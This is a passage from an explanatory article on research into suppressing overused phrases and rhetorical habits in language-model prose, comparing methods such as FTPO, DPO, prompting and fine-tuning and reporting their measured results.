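FTPO removed 83 to 92% of the listed phrases, and story quality never fell more than 1% below the original. DPO removed 80 to 82%. Paech and colleagues report that DPO lowered quality by 6 to 15 points, although the scores in the table show a drop of 5 to 13. With 2,000 entries, FTPO also lowered Gemma's accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 59.0% to 55.9%, but with 8,000 the accuracy was unchanged.

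DPO's results also depend on its settings. With a stronger pull toward the original model, DPO reduced quality by less than 1%, but it removed only 75% of a list of 1,000 phrases, compared with 94% for FTPO. On Llama 3.3 70B, FTPO removed only 66%. That model was easily damaged, so the researchers trained only its output layer.

Only language models judged the quality of the stories. GPT-5 scored the ordinary stories, mostly for faults such as bad grammar, incoherence and repetition, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long ones. These scores should reveal a broken model, but they are weaker evidence that readers would like its writing, especially since GPT-5 missed most of the passages that professional editors marked as bad. Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the test with human raters. The test also covered only fiction, so the method may do better or worse on reports and emails.

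### The "not X but Y" figure

Epanorthosis is the figure of speech in which a writer corrects a statement for effect, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The denial is ornate here because no reader needed it. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Federico Boggia counted three forms of the figure in texts by people and by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude:

| Genre | People, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words |
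|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| News | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 |

Claude used the figure about twice as often as people in speeches and a sixth as often in informal answers. Only these two differences were significant at the usual 5% level, and neither would remain so after correcting for the seven comparisons made. The human speeches are by Lincoln, Jefferson and others of their time, so the difference in speeches may reflect period as well as authorship.

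The counting program also produces false matches, especially in human text. When two people checked an Italian version of it, 82% of its matches in model text were genuine, but only 17% in human text, where "not" and "but" usually mark an ordinary contrast. If the English version made errors at the same rates, the ratio for speeches would rise from 2.2 to about 11, and the underuse in informal answers would nearly disappear. The check included only 26 passages of model text, so these corrected figures are very rough, but they suggest that models do overuse the pattern in speeches and may not underuse it in informal answers.

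Boggia then tried several remedies in Italian. The figures are averages over speeches, advertising and argumentative essays:

| Remedy | Before, per 10,000 words | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction to avoid the figure | 42.9 | 15.0 |
| Keep the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Have the model rewrite its draft | 59.9 | 0 |
| Train an adapter with DPO | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Train an adapter with supervised fine-tuning | 75.4 | 1.7 |

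The instruction reduced use of the figure by 72% in speeches, 70% in essays and 48% in advertising, though the drop in advertising could easily be due to chance. Spelling out the forbidden patterns in the instruction did not make the models use them more here. The two larger Claude models stopped using the figure, while the smallest used it about half as often as before.

Boggia trained an adapter, a small set of add-on weights, for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain examples nearly eliminated the figure of speech, while an earlier attempt with DPO on 570 pairs failed. The attempts differed in more than method, and Paech and colleagues reduced listed phrases with DPO, so the failure may be weak evidence about DPO in general.

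Eliminating the rhetorical figure goes too far, because people use it too and sometimes need it to make a correction. A developer can scale the adapter down instead. At 75% strength, the model's essays contained the figure 12.3 times per 10,000 words, close to the human rate of about 12. But at 25% strength, the rate in advertising rose from 68.5 to 96. Each setting had only two prompts per genre, so these differences may be due to chance. Boggia read some of the outputs and found them coherent, but didn't measure whether their meaning had changed. A change in meaning is the main risk of this kind of training.

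The fine-tuning result shows that a few hundred example answers can remove a habit. This makes it more plausible that example answers could also create one, but doesn't show that they did. Boggia attributes the habit mainly to preference training, but did not compare a base model with its tuned version.

### Training on a chosen author

Fine-tuning can change much more than one figure of speech. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked expert writers and models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. For 30 of those authors, they also fine-tuned a separate version of ChatGPT on the author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author.

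Readers with graduate training in creative writing had previously preferred the human passages, but they chose the fine-tuned model's passage for its quality about 58% of the time. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages by models that weren't fine-tuned, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

The researchers also examined why these readers tended to dislike detectable passages. Measures of style, chiefly the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of the link between a high detection score and a low preference before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards. Clichés were therefore part of the problem, but deleting them would probably have left most of what these readers disliked.

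A second group of 516 college-educated readers preferred the quality of the models' passages even before the models were fine-tuned. Raters like these would reward a chatbot's usual style even if experts disliked it.

These models date from 2024, but the experiment is good evidence that new examples can override the style left by earlier training, including preference training. It doesn't show that fine-tuning makes prose plain, since a model trained on an ornate author would presumably learn to write ornately. The 50 authors included Annie Ernaux, who is known for her bare style, but also Salman Rushdie, whose style is more ornate.

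### Does one mannerism replace another?

When a program blocks a phrase, the replacement comes from the same model and may be just as ornate. Suppose that after "a vibrant", a model gives "tapestry" a probability of 50%, "mosaic" 20% and "mix" 10%. Banning "tapestry" doubles the chance of "mix" to 20%, but it also doubles the chance of "mosaic" to 40%.

Paech and colleagues allow for this in their software. After blocking the first list of phrases, it profiles the new output and can add newly overused phrases to the list. According to a comment in the settings, further rounds catch "slop that emerges after the initial set is banned", and two rounds are usually enough. But the suppression rates cover only listed phrases, and the researchers didn't test whether the replacements were plainer.

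Lists of banned phrases also miss variants. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* suggests that a model's stock phrases are patterns of meaning in which it can substitute a synonym or another form of a word. For example, banning "voice barely above a whisper" wouldn't stop a model from writing "voice scarcely louder than a breath".

A notorious word can become rare again in published writing without the prose becoming easier to read. In the conference papers that Kosch and colleagues examined, "delve" and its other forms rose from 7 occurrences per million words in 2022 to 64 in 2024, then fell to 6 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 12 to 83 and then to 123, so the two words together were almost as common in 2026 as in 2024. Between 2024 and 2026, the papers' reading-ease score fell from 26.5 to 18.6, which means they became harder to read. Authors and newer models may both have contributed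 to these changes, on top of the older trend toward denser prose.

Recent models have other habits that a list of ornate words would miss. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, up to ten times each. The typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did, and every model had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts, which were mostly old emails, blogs and short messages. But many models kept starting their answers to a task with the same five words, and Mistral Large did so nearly every time, even when the researchers ignored greetings. These repeated openings aren't ornate, so they don't show one ornate habit replacing another, but they do show that a model can stop overusing its best-known words and still write by formula.

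A human editor can change phrases that aren't on a list and choose replacements without relying on the model. For example, where a model might replace "tapestry" with "mosaic", an editor can drop the metaphor and give the number of visitors. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) cites a study in which expert editing reduced clichés and awkward constructions in model text, and creative writing experts preferred the edited versions.
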